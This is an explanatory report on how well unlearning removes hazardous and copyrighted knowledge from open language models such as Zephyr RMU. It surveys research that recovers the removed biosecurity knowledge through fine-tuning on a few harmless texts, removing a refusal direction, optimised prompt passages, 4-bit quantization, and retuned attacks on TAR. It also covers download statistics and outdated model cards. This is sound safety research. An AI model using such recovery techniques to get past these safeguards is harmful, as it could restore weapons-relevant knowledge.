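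Jang and colleagues also trained probes on Zephyr RMU and Zephyr ELM. They could read nothing useful from Zephyr RMU, with or without the filler text, but could read the answers from Zephyr ELM once the filler text was added.

Jang and colleagues describe RMU as showing robust knowledge removal, but their data support a narrower claim, that rewording a question does not recover the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues had already found this with the same model, and then recovered the full score by other means. Jang and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the model's output and token probabilities, so they never intervened on the activations. They did probe activations, but these already contained the noise.

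One of their side results fits the trigger account well. On the original questions, Zephyr RMU replied with one of the four letters only 37% of the time, and those replies were right 39% of the time. When it wrote something else, the most probable letter was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. Jang and colleagues take the first figure as some support for a hypothesis they credit to Doshi and Stickland, that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge in the output. The noise may also have been weaker on some questions than on others. If so, the model lost both the answer and the ability to write a letter where the noise was strong, and kept some of both where it was weak.

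### Tests from 2026

In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues included a control that earlier tests of both releases had lacked. They fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr 7B beta, apparently the one Li and colleagues released, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They measured its accuracy on a cloze version of WMDP-Bio, which scores a model on the text of the answers rather than on a choice of letter. Accuracy rose from 28.07% to 36.25%, mostly during the first pass over the maths problems.

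They gave the same maths training to a model from the Deep Ignorance project, whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the data before pretraining. Its accuracy rose from 24.63% to 25.19%. Maths problems contain no virology, so a model with nothing to recover would be expected to change little. The two models differ in other ways, including general ability, but the comparison makes it hard to explain the RMU model's gain as a side effect of more training. Shang and colleagues do not give the original Zephyr's cloze score, so it is unclear what share of the lost accuracy the RMU model recovered.

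Fine-tuning on maths recovered less of the hazardous knowledge than Łucki and colleagues recovered with ten biology texts, though the measures differ. Maths may be too far from biology to undo the trigger fully. Even partial recovery matters in practice, because a developer who adapted Zephyr RMU for maths tutoring could bring back some of the hazardous knowledge by accident.

Variants of the method seem to share the weakness. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tests two new forms of representation misdirection, the family that includes RMU, and reports that their mechanism "may not be true erasure" and that they are not robust to recovery attempts. Its re-run of RMU on Zephyr scored 26.5% on WMDP and 55.3% on MMLU, both below the published file's scores, which is another reason not to treat re-runs as copies.

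*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, examined whether unlearned models simply refuse to answer, using checkpoints from six methods that had unlearned WMDP's biosecurity material. A direction responsible for refusal could be isolated cleanly in only one, a variant called ILU-RMU, and removing it cut refusals from 98% to 0%. Plain RMU does not seem to work by refusal, which is consistent with the gibberish it produces.

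### What a recovered score says about harm

The best result on the published file, 64.7%, is within a third of a percentage point of the original Zephyr's score. A higher score would not be expected, because the tests add no knowledge. The original is a 7-billion-weight model from 2023 that anyone can already download.

Zephyr RMU could regain its multiple-choice score without becoming useful again. Łucki and colleagues collected 24 optimised passages that raised its accuracy by different amounts and looked at what the model then wrote. They could fairly easily make it give a coherent, confident answer, but the answers were often wrong, and the passages that gave the highest accuracy did not always give the most fluent text. Someone asking for help would have received either a plausible mistake or an illegible reply. When Arditi and Chughtai removed the noise, the model also became fluent,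 but it answered a biology question differently from the original model.

Fine-tuning is probably more serious in this respect. Łucki and colleagues also measured its effect by multiple choice, but the model regained almost all of its original score after training on ten ordinary texts and kept its general ability, so it most likely regained its ability to write about the subject too. Hu and colleagues report a similar risk for unlearned models in general, which could produce harmful output after further training on public medical articles.

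None of these researchers asked people to attempt anything with a recovered model, and WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous knowledge, so a score of 64.7% is weak evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. It is much stronger evidence against Li and colleagues' argument that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, because Zephyr RMU scored low before recovery but still had the knowledge.

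This would matter most for a developer who applied RMU to a far more capable model and kept the original private. If the unlearned model's weights leaked, or the company published them because of the low score, fine-tuning on ten harmless documents might undo the protection. The risk is smaller if users can reach the model only through an interface, since an attacker would need either permission to fine-tune it or questions altered in the right places. Li and colleagues proposed repeating the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, but they offered no defense against altered questions. The only published hint of how hard that attack would be is that altered questions carried over from Zephyr to Mixtral.

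## Does quantizing an unlearned model bring the knowledge back?

Łucki and colleagues deliberately tried to recover the knowledge Zephyr RMU had lost, but people who quantize a model usually just want it to run on their own computer. A 4-bit copy of Zephyr RMU would need less than 4 gigabytes, about a quarter of the published size, and a GGUF copy already exists. If rounding the weights undid the unlearning, users of such copies could get the knowledge back without trying.

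Companies that keep their models private could have the same problem. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) describes a regulator who checks an unlearned model at 16 bits while the company serves it to customers at 4 bits, so the regulator would have approved a different model from the one in use. This matters for RMU because Li and colleagues intended it for models behind an interface, where the provider chooses the precision.

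### How rounding can undo a small change

The simplest way to quantize is round-to-nearest. The program takes a block of weights *W*, finds the largest absolute value in it, and computes a step size:

*s* = max|*W*| / 2^(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of bits. The program divides each weight by *s* and stores the nearest whole number, the weight's level. To run the model, it multiplies the level by *s*. Eight bits allow 256 levels and four bits only 16, so a 4-bit step is 16 times as wide as an 8-bit one.

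Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7, and unlearning changes another weight in the block from 0.200 to 0.210.

| | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.7 / 8 = 0.0875 | 0.7 / 128 ≈ 0.0055 |
| Original weight, 0.200 | 2.29 steps, level 2 | 36.6 steps, level 37 |
| Unlearned weight, 0.210 | 2.40 steps, level 2 | 38.4 steps, level 38 |
| Values in the running model | 0.175 for both | 0.202 and 0.208 |

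The change to the weight survives 8-bit quantization but not 4-bit quantization. If rounding to 4 bits erased the changes to nearly all the weights that unlearning had altered, the 4-bit copies of the unlearned and original models would be almost identical and would have the same knowledge.

Some small changes survive at 4 bits. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is at about 0.219, so a weight that training moved from 0.215 to 0.225 would round to level 3 instead of level 2. Its value in the quantized model would rise by 0.0875, almost nine times the change made in training. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, about 11% of changes of 0.01 would cross one. The 4-bit copy would then contain a few oversized changes instead of many small ones, and only a test can show whether those are enough to suppress the knowledge.

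### From 21% to 83%

In October 2024, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) reported such tests on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, MUSE supplies two versions of ICLM-7B, which had not seen the series in pretraining. Its developers fine-tuned the first version on the novels and material from a Harry Potter fan wiki, and the second on the wiki material alone. Good unlearning should make the first version behave like the second. The tests of Microsoft's file lacked this kind of comparison model. For the news articles, MUSE uses Llama 2 7B in the same way.

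Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on models trained on the unwanted text. The methods were gradient ascent, which raises the loss on that text, and NPO, a gentler method with a similar aim, each used alone or with one of two utility constraints. One constraint adds ordinary training on the text to keep, and the other penalises the model for changing its predictions on that text. They scored, from 0 to 100, how closely the models' output matched a reference when continuing passages and when answering questions.

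Unlearning methods with a utility constraint left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in the model at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. The table shows some of the Harry Potter scores at full precision and at 4 bits.

| Model | Continuing the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and wiki | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
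| Trained on wiki only | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO, with extra training on the wiki | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |

The continuation scores are the clearest evidence. The score for gradient ascent with the penalty rose from 13.0 to 75.6 after quantization, 89% of the quantized original's score. The wiki-only model stayed near 14 at both precisions, so the recovered score must come from what the unlearned model had learned from the novels.

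The scores on questions about the novels are less informative, because the wiki-only model could answer some of those questions. At 4 bits it scored 24.1 and the original model scored 36.8, so only about 13 points reflect knowledge that came from the novels themselves.

On the wiki questions, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with the penalty improved when quantized to 4 bits, from 33.7 to 51.3, almost exactly the quantized original's score. This result is more surprising because quantization normally makes a model somewhat worse, and both comparison models did worse at 4 bits. It is hard to explain unless rounding brought the unlearned model's weights close to the original's.

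The recovery is large, but its exact size is less certain. Zhang and colleagues give the same method a full-precision continuation score of 13.0 in one table and 23.8 in a later one. The 4-bit score is 75.6 in both tables.

GPTQ and AWQ, two more elaborate 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding on the news articles. The sample text is usually general, such as Wikipedia articles, so reducing errors on it does not specifically preserve changes that affect only the forgotten material.

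The recovery was smaller on RWKU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about them from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit quantization brought it back up to 49.3. With NPO, quantization raised the score from 36.1 to 42.7. The 83% average for MUSE therefore doesn't hold for every benchmark.

### Why plain gradient ascent seemed immune

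Models unlearned by gradient ascent without a constraint scored zero on the novels at every precision, but they also scored zero on the wiki questions they were supposed to keep answering. The loss has no upper limit and nothing holds the weights near their old values, so training can go on changing them until the model is useless. Changes that large can survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues call the apparent success misleading for this reason.

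A constraint keeps the changes small so that the model stays useful. Developers of unlearning methods also choose low learning rates, which limit how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues used 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 8B. With their optimiser, a step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so a weight pushed the same way for 1,000 steps would move by about 0.01, the size of the change that disappeared in the worked example.

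The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though. MUSE's developers had taught ICLM-7B the novels by fine-tuning at the same rate, and most of that memorisation survived 4-bit quantization. That fine-tuning was unconstrained and covered more text, so it probably moved the weights further. This suggests that low learning rates make unlearning fragile mainly when combined with a constraint.

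### Making the changes larger

Zhang and colleagues tried making the small changes larger. They raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model that responded most strongly to the text to be forgotten. With gradient ascent and the penalty, the continuation score on the novels was then 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. But this approach sometimes damaged the model seriously. With gradient ascent and extra training on the wiki, its score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to 0.0. They also found that the results depended heavily on the settings.

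Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, kept the original weights fixed while training low-rank adapters at a high learning rate. They then added the adapters to the original weights and quantized the result. On the novels, their version of gradient ascent with the penalty scored 0.00 on continuation at full precision and 0.14 at 4 bits. It scored zero at both precisions on questions about the novels.

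Their comparison models, however, raise doubts about how general the original problem is. These models were trained with ordinary fine-tuning instead of adapters, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On the novels, gradient ascent with the penalty scored 0.00 on continuation at both precisions, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that the score rose to 75.6. Across all four constrained methods and both collections, only one memorisation score rose at 4 bits, by one point, and most of the others fell.

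Some of those models had little to recover because the unlearning had barely worked. On the news articles, for example, gradient ascent with extra training on retained text still scored 52.2 on continuation, against 56.9 for the original. That doesn't explain the zeros on the novels. One possible cause is that the two groups tuned the strength of the constraint separately, since a weaker constraint would allow larger changes to the weights. Whatever the cause, models unlearned with the same method but different settings can revert almost completely at 4 bits or not at all. Abitante and colleagues write that ordinary fine-tuning often makes changes too small to survive quantization, but their own figures hardly support this.

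### Separate adapters and merged models

Khan and Sohel also trained adapters, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, but kept them separate from the main weights in their main experiment. They had the model forget 400 questions and answers about 40 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then simulated the effect of 4-bit rounding on the adapters. After gradient ascent, the model answered 2.8% of the forgotten questions correctly, and rounding raised this to 26.2%. With extra training on retained questions, rounding raised the figure from 0.8% to 15.1%.

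The pattern changed when they merged the adapters into the model and quantized the merged model with bitsandbytes, a widely used program. This table shows the share of forgotten questions that the merged models answered correctly.

| Method | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7.0% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Gradient ascent with extra training on retained questions | 4.3% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
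| SalUn, which changes only selected weights | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Two of the 8-bit copies showed some recovery and the 4-bit copies showed none, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found. Khan and Sohel attribute the 4-bit result to the program's NF4 format, which spaces its levels unevenly and, they say, shrinks the adapters' contribution further. They report only the scores on forgotten questions here, so the drop at 4 bits may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

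Khan and Sohel's simulated 8-bit results are hard to trust. Every method scored exactly zero, including NPO, which had failed to unlearn and still answered 63.6% of the questions it was meant to forget correctly at full precision. If 8-bit rounding were harmless, as they conclude, NPO's score should have stayed near 63.6%, so the simulation probably broke something. Their experiments also can't show how RMU responds to rounding, because RMU had failed to unlearn too, with 58.0% correct.

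They conclude that no method can forget well, keep its other abilities and resist 4-bit quantization at once. A model trained with their own method, which simulates the rounding during training, answered only 4.4% of the forgotten questions after 4-bit rounding, but it also answered only 4.5% of the questions it was supposed to keep. One run in their appendix contradicts the conclusion. A model unlearned with SalUn at its published settings answered 1.3% of the forgotten questions, 56.4% of the retained ones, and 4.4% of the forgotten ones after simulated 4-bit rounding, which meets all three of their thresholds. Two repeats with different random seeds missed the 5% threshold for 4-bit rounding by less than a percentage point, so the three goals seem to conflict in most cases but not all.

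### A close relative of RMU

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant positive result for RMU because its method is similar. Like RMU, it changes only the MLP output weights in a few neighbouring layers, but it pushes activations away from their original values instead of towards a random target. KUDA also removes the parts of each update that would most affect ordinary text.

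Fang and colleagues tested their unlearning method, KUDA, on benchmarks including WMDP. On Zephyr 7B beta, KUDA scored 29.9% on biosecurity, 26.8% on cybersecurity and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 29.2%, 27.9% and 56.9% in their own re-run of RMU. They also quantized models unlearned with KUDA to 4 and 8 bits, following Zhang and colleagues' procedure, and reported no evident recovery of the knowledge. This suggests that changes to a few layers can survive quantization. But they were testing their own method, and RMU's changes may be smaller or differently distributed.

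### What this means for the two published files

Zhang and colleagues did not test Microsoft's Harry Potter model or Zephyr RMU, and none of the three later papers reports a 4-bit score for either model. Shostack tested a GGUF version of Microsoft's model but didn't ask the unconverted model the same questions, so his test can't show whether quantization brought knowledge back. The question therefore remains open for both models, and evidence from other models gives only a rough idea of what to expect.

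Microsoft's model seems a likely candidate for recovery. Eldan and Russinovich trained it for at most 120 steps, which at the learning rate Zhang and colleagues used would move a weight by no more than about 0.0012. In the worked example, that is 1.4% of a 4-bit step and about a fifth of an 8-bit step. Eldan and Russinovich may have used a different learning rate, and they had no retain set to limit changes to the weights, but the model's general ability barely changed, which also points to small changes. However, the published file has no separate adapters, and Khan and Sohel found no 4-bit recovery once they had merged theirs. Abitante and colleagues' results of zero are another reason for caution.

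The most direct evidence on Zephyr RMU is a re-run of RMU by Zhang and colleagues on the version of ICLM-7B trained on the novels. Quantization raised that model's continuation score from 14.2 to 50.5. But RMU had also destroyed its ability to answer the wiki questions, which cover related material, and quantization raised that score from zero at full precision to 41.8. The re-run shows that quantization can remove RMU's noise, but it is weak evidence about Zephyr RMU, which was trained with other settings on another subject and kept nearly all its general ability.

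RMU changes only three of Zephyr's 32 layers, so each changed weight probably has to move further than it would if the changes were spread over the whole model. The changes may still be tiny. RMU's target is a vector of 4,096 numbers with a length of 6.5, so a typical number in it is about 0.1. As an invented example, if 100 neurons, each with an activation of 1, contributed equally to that 0.1, each would need to change one output weight by only 0.001. With ten neurons, the change would be 0.01. In a block whose largest weight is 0.7, both changes are far below the 4-bit step of 0.0875.

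Small weight changes could still add up to enough noise after quantization, because RMU's noise needs only a consistent push in one direction. If most of the changes push the same way, the few weights that cross a rounding boundary will also jump that way, each by a full step, and together they might push about as hard as before. This works best when weights are spread evenly between the boundaries. If most weights in a block are much smaller than the largest one, they sit close to zero, few are near a boundary, and most of the push disappears. Smaller blocks often have a smaller largest weight and therefore a finer step, so one 4-bit format could remove the noise while another preserves it.

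Anyone could measure this, because the original and unlearned weights of both models are public. For Zephyr, a tester could quantize both versions with the same program, count how many weights in layers 5 to 7 round to the same level in both, and run WMDP on each. The tester needs the quantized original for comparison because quantization can lower scores by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it cut the original model's score on questions about the novels from 59.4 to 36.8. So a quantized Zephyr RMU might score well below the full-precision original even if it had recovered everything that a 4-bit Zephyr can still show.

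## Who downloads these models, and what has been built from them?

Anyone can download a quantized copy of Zephyr RMU from the Hugging Face Hub, although it is still unclear whether quantization restores the model's hazardous knowledge. How much that matters depends partly on how many people run such copies and what they use them for. The Hub has only indirect evidence of this: download counts, likes, discussion threads, and models whose uploaders say they started from one of the two releases. This evidence suggests that both releases have a small audience, probably mostly researchers.

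### What counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain "query files," because counting every file in a repository could make one user look like dozens. The usual query file is config.json, a short list of the model's settings that software normally reads before it loads the weights. A "download" of Microsoft's Harry Potter model is therefore a request for a 630-byte file, whether or not the user went on to fetch the 27 gigabytes of weights.

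Hugging Face's download counts include both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only basic information about it, such as its size. Software that already has a copy of a model often sends a HEAD request to check whether the file on the Hub has changed, so someone who loads a saved copy every morning may add a download a day. A saved copy would add nothing to the count only if the software loaded it without contacting the Hub, although one user in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* tells another that saved copies produce no further counts.

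Hugging Face counts GGUF downloads differently. Each GGUF file contains everything a program needs to run the model, so Hugging Face counts every file separately. It acknowledges that this overcounts people who copy a whole repository, but expects most people to download a single file.

The table applies these rules to some things a user might do.

| What someone does | Downloads added |
|---|---|
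| Reads the model card in a browser | 0 |
| Fetches only the weights of the Harry Potter model | 0 |
| Runs 200 jobs on a computing cluster, each of which requests config.json | 200 |
| Downloads one GGUF file | 1 |
| Copies a repository with twelve GGUF files | 12 |
| Copies the model from a colleague's disk | 0 |
| Puts 10,000 questions to a copy on a hosting company's servers | 0 |

A count of 200 could mean 200 people or one person running many experiments. Hugging Face confirms in *Publisher Analytics*, its description of the statistics that paying organisations get, that it doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user. Publishers on its Enterprise Plus plan can buy logs of individual requests, which include a scrambled user ID or internet address, the country, and whether the request was GET or HEAD. Microsoft or the Center for AI Safety could use those logs to estimate how many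 different people had downloaded their models, but the logs would not show what those people did with the models.

The counters are also sometimes unreliable. The user who started the forum thread had published two models whose counts stayed at zero for months, until Hugging Face's support staff traced the problem to a tag on the models' pages. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (June 2026) described a different fault. A user who had been recording the all-time totals of popular models every day found that three of them were falling, which a running total should never do. The total for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Someone who appears to be a Hugging Face employee replied that this is a known issue and that the team is working on it.

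### The figures for the two releases

The download count on a model's page covers the previous 30 days. These are the most recent dated figures for the two releases and for other parts of the WMDP project.

| Repository | Date | Downloads in the previous month | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model | late 2024 or late 2025 | 720 | 37 (February 2025) |
| Zephyr RMU | June 2026 | 201 | 5 |
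| Mixtral RMU | June 2026 | 26 | 2 |
| WMDP test questions | June 2026 | 25,700 | 27 |
| WMDP training texts, main collection | June 2026 | 1,900 | 5 |
| WMDP biosecurity forget set | June 2026 | 565 | 3 |

Microsoft's figure of 720 monthly downloads equals 24 requests a day, and the Center for AI Safety's figure of 201 for Zephyr RMU equals about seven. The difference is weak evidence that the Harry Potter model is more popular, because the two figures come from different years and one busy research group could account for either. Monthly figures also change quickly. The table lists 565 downloads for the biosecurity forget set, but the page for OPTML Group's *Reva*, also from June 2026, lists 786 for the same texts.

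Likes are a cruder measure of interest, but harder to inflate by accident because each account can like a model only once. The Harry Potter model had 34 likes on Microsoft's page in August 2024, ten months after its release, and gained three more in the following six months. Zephyr RMU had three likes in September 2024 and still had three the next April. Most of the interest in Microsoft's model therefore came early, when it was in the news, and Zephyr RMU never drew much interest on the Hub.

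The WMDP test questions had about 128 times as many downloads as Zephyr RMU, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because Hugging Face counts datasets differently from models. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download. If a laboratory started 100 jobs at once from the same address, and each loaded both the questions and Zephyr RMU, the dataset would gain one download and the model could gain 100. In that case the rules would raise the model's count relative to the dataset's, so they probably don't explain the gap.

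A more likely explanation is that the test is useful to many more people. Developers can run WMDP on any language model, and evaluation software may download the questions again for each run, while Zephyr RMU interests mainly people who study unlearning. Researchers need the training texts, which have 1,900 downloads, to re-run RMU or try a new method on another model. Some of the research that grew out of this project would therefore not appear in the checkpoint's download count.

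### Copies and derivatives of Zephyr RMU

The best-documented derivative is a GGUF conversion of Zephyr RMU by TensorBlock, a group that converts open models to that format. TensorBlock uploaded twelve files on 21 November 2024, according to the history of its *Zephyr_RMU-GGUF* (2024). They range from 2 to 8 bits in precision and from 2.5 to 7.2 gigabytes in size. In April 2025, Hugging Face listed them as the only quantized version of Zephyr RMU.

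At that time, the page for TensorBlock's *cais/Zephyr_RMU* showed 114 downloads in the previous month. That could mean fewer than ten people if everyone copied the whole repository, or as many as 114 if everyone took a single file. TensorBlock gives sample commands for downloading either one file or all the files that match a pattern. The sample pattern matches two of the 4-bit files, so a user who copied that command would count twice. The number of users is probably between ten and 114, but it could be lower because one person can download the same file repeatedly.

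TensorBlock recommends one of the three 4-bit files and two of the 5-bit files. It labels each file by how much quality the model loses in conversion, the usual concern for people who run models at home, but doesn't mention that rounding might undo the unlearning. A user who picks the recommended 4-bit file is therefore running a version whose unlearning hasn't been tested. A researcher could use the same files to test it, because they cover every common precision.

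Another upload on the Hub, by the user saisasanky, is named *zephyr_rmu*. Its weights take up about 29 gigabytes, twice as much as the Center for AI Safety's, which implies four bytes per weight instead of two. It could be the published model saved at a higher precision, or the result of someone running RMU again on Zephyr. Comparing the weights would show which, because a converted copy would have the same values as the published model.

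Michigan State University's OPTML Group built Reva with WMDP's biosecurity forget set, but started from the original Zephyr 7B beta instead of Zephyr RMU. Hugging Face counted Reva as one of 147 fine-tunes of the original model. In June 2026, Reva's model card was empty and it had two downloads in the previous month. Researchers who develop an unlearning method generally need a model that still has the knowledge they want to remove, so they have little reason to build on one that has already been unlearned. The small number of Zephyr RMU derivatives is therefore a poor measure of its influence on research.

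### Adapters and demos of the Harry Potter model

The Hub lists several LoRA (low-rank) adapters for Microsoft's model. In May 2024 a user called coolguyleo published two that name it as their base. coolguyleo trained the first, *harry-20*, with 20 passes over the data, and started training the second about 25 minutes later, with 200 passes. Each adapter takes up 134 megabytes and contains about 34 million parameters, half a percent as many as the model.

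Hugging Face listed three adapters for Microsoft's model in February 2025. The third could be *harry-400*, which the user coolguyleo also uploaded, though the name alone doesn't establish that. The 20-pass adapter had one download in the previous month.

The adapters' function is unknown. The coolguyleo upload lists its training data as "an unknown dataset", and its sections on intended uses and limitations read "More information needed". This is placeholder text that the software generates automatically for the uploader to complete. The training text might have been the Harry Potter novels, something unrelated, or more material meant to make the model forget.

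Even if the adapters produced accurate details from the books, those details could have come from the undisclosed training text, so they would be weak evidence of what Microsoft's weights retained.

Several people also set up demos, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, where visitors can try a model without downloading it. One user created a demo of Microsoft's model on 4 October 2023, the day of the announcement, and never changed it. In January 2025 it displayed a runtime error. Another user's copy of that demo was asleep in September 2024, which happens to Spaces that nobody visits. A third person's demo of Microsoft's model also displayed an error in January 2025. The owner of a fourth copy had reported it as "Not working".

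None of these demos took much effort to build. The two with public file sizes each have a 94-byte program, about enough to name the model and open a text box. People probably built the demos out of brief curiosity after the announcement, and none had received a like.

No known merged model is listed as having either release as a parent, and no known fine-tune of either is presented as a finished product. Some may still exist, because the Hub relies mainly on uploaders to name the base model in the model card, and they can leave it out. People can also modify a model privately, and Zephyr RMU's licence doesn't require them to publish the result.

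### Test subject or working model?

Almost all documented use of both models is research. At least four outside studies examined each model, including *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Little of this work appears on the Hub. For example, Łucki and colleagues made fine-tuned, pruned and otherwise altered versions of Zephyr RMU, but researchers have little reason to upload such versions after measuring them. Shostack converted the Harry Potter model on his own computer, so his copy isn't on the Hub either.

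People who want a working assistant have little reason to choose either release. The original models are also free to download and score slightly better on general tests, and the unlearned versions offer ordinary users no advantage to make up for that. By 2026, developers looking for a small open model could also choose much newer ones, such as Qwen3.5-4B, which had about 18 million all-time downloads even after Hugging Face's total had fallen.

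There could still be private users who don't appear in any of this evidence. A school might use the Harry Potter model in a classroom exercise, or a company might use Zephyr RMU because its lawyers approved of its description. Each would need to request config.json only once, and so might add very little to the download count.

### Did the publishers update their model cards?

Newcomers to either model will probably start with its model card, but no dated version of either card included the outside findings.

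As of February 2025, the last change recorded in the history of Microsoft's repository was a licence update on 4 October 2023. Shi and colleagues published the first outside test later that month, so the model card predates every test described in the earlier sections. The card still includes Microsoft's claim to have erased even the knowledge from Wikipedia, and the warning about minor leaks.

The warning about leaks is accurate, but the outside tests make "minor" hard to defend. The examples on Microsoft's card also make the unlearning look more successful than it was. In every one, the unlearned model fails to recognise the books, although Eldan and Russinovich reported several leaks in their paper. The model says that Harry's two best friends are a talking cat and a dragon, and it identifies Snape as a character from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. The card also gives two incompatible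 replies to "Who is Harry Potter?", one describing him as the young Australian with diabetes and the other as a British actor, writer and director.

The Center for AI Safety created its model card for Zephyr RMU on 23 April 2024 and corrected the citation the next day, according to the page's history. In June 2026, nearly two years after Arditi and Chughtai showed that much of the unlearning was shallow, Hugging Face still listed the repository's last update as 24 April 2024. The card's four scores are still correct, and outside testers got similar ones when they ran the model without any intervention. But the card has no warning that those testers then recovered the biosecurity score.

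The center updated both forget sets on 29 May 2025, so an abandoned account doesn't explain the unchanged model card. The Hub also lets outsiders start discussions or propose edits to a model card, but in April 2025 the Center for AI Safety's page for Zephyr RMU had neither, open or closed. The Harry Potter model had four discussion threads in February 2025, a modest response to its developers' public request for attempts to recover the knowledge. The researchers who took up that request published their results in papers instead.

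Text from both model cards has reached people outside the field, which weakens the case for leaving the cards unchanged. The argument for leaving them is that they record what the publishers measured at release, and that researchers who study these models can be expected to know the later papers.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service includes the Harry Potter model in its catalogue, with instructions for running it there. The entry lists August 2025 as its last update, but it still has the original description, including the claim about Wikipedia, so the change was probably technical. A customer who reads only the catalogue would learn that the model is for research purposes, but not that researchers have since tested it.

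Featherless, a company that runs open models for its customers, repeats the four scores in its June 2026 listing of the Center for AI Safety's model. It also calls Zephyr RMU "ideal" for applications that need to avoid harmful information in specific fields while keeping strong general abilities, a claim that does not appear in the Center for AI Safety's card.

The recommendation has some merit, since Li and colleagues designed RMU for models behind an interface, and Featherless customers use the model that way. But once someone has found the optimised text that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question, anyone can use it without access to the weights. A health information service built on Zephyr RMU could also answer harmless questions about bacteria with gibberish.

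## Did later unlearned releases hold up better?

Li and colleagues acknowledged that anyone with a model's weights could bring back unlearned knowledge by training the model further. Most researchers who worked on unlearned models after Zephyr RMU tried to fix that weakness. Some simulated this retraining while training their models, or looked for weights where small changes would not undo the unlearning. One group left the hazardous text out of the training data. That approach has the best results so far, although most of the evidence comes from its developers.

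### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which includes fine-tuning attacks in the training itself. Several of the researchers had also worked on WMDP. TAR starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct and first scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. This resembles RMU, but it gives each token its own random direction and covers every layer. After this stage alone, fine-tuning brought the biosecurity score back to 61.6% on average.

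The second stage has 750 rounds. In each one, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · (average over attacks of *L*_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the two λs balance resistance to attacks against the model's other abilities. *L*_TR is lowest when the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, so it cannot predict how a hazardous text continues. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried simply raising the attacker's loss, but the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and soon fell again.

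This table shows their biosecurity results on Llama 3 8B Instruct, as percentages of correct answers. The MMLU scores leave out subjects close to biosecurity.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack, average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU (re-run) | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

On average across 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default, TAR was far more resistant than RMU. However, it lowered the model's MMLU score by 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU.

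The protection also depends on which attacks the developers train against. A two-stage attack that Tamirisa and colleagues left out of training raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%. When they included a short version of it, the full attack raised the score to only 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch individual weaknesses, but it also means an attacker may succeed with an attack the developers didn't think of.

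### The outside test of TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the biosecurity models that TAR's developers had published. They quote the developers' original claim that the models resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

They ran three of the developers' own attacks five times each, using the developers' code and shuffling the training texts differently for each run. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected Llama. The original figures all fell within the range of the five runs, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported them. An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so the maximum matters more than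 the average.

Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks had failed. TAR had made the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, so the weights probably changed too much at once and the model broke. An ordinary change to the training schedule prevented most of the instability, and the attack then succeeded consistently. Fine-tuning on the biology texts that TAR was not meant to unlearn also recovered much of the score. As with Zephyr RMU, this suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

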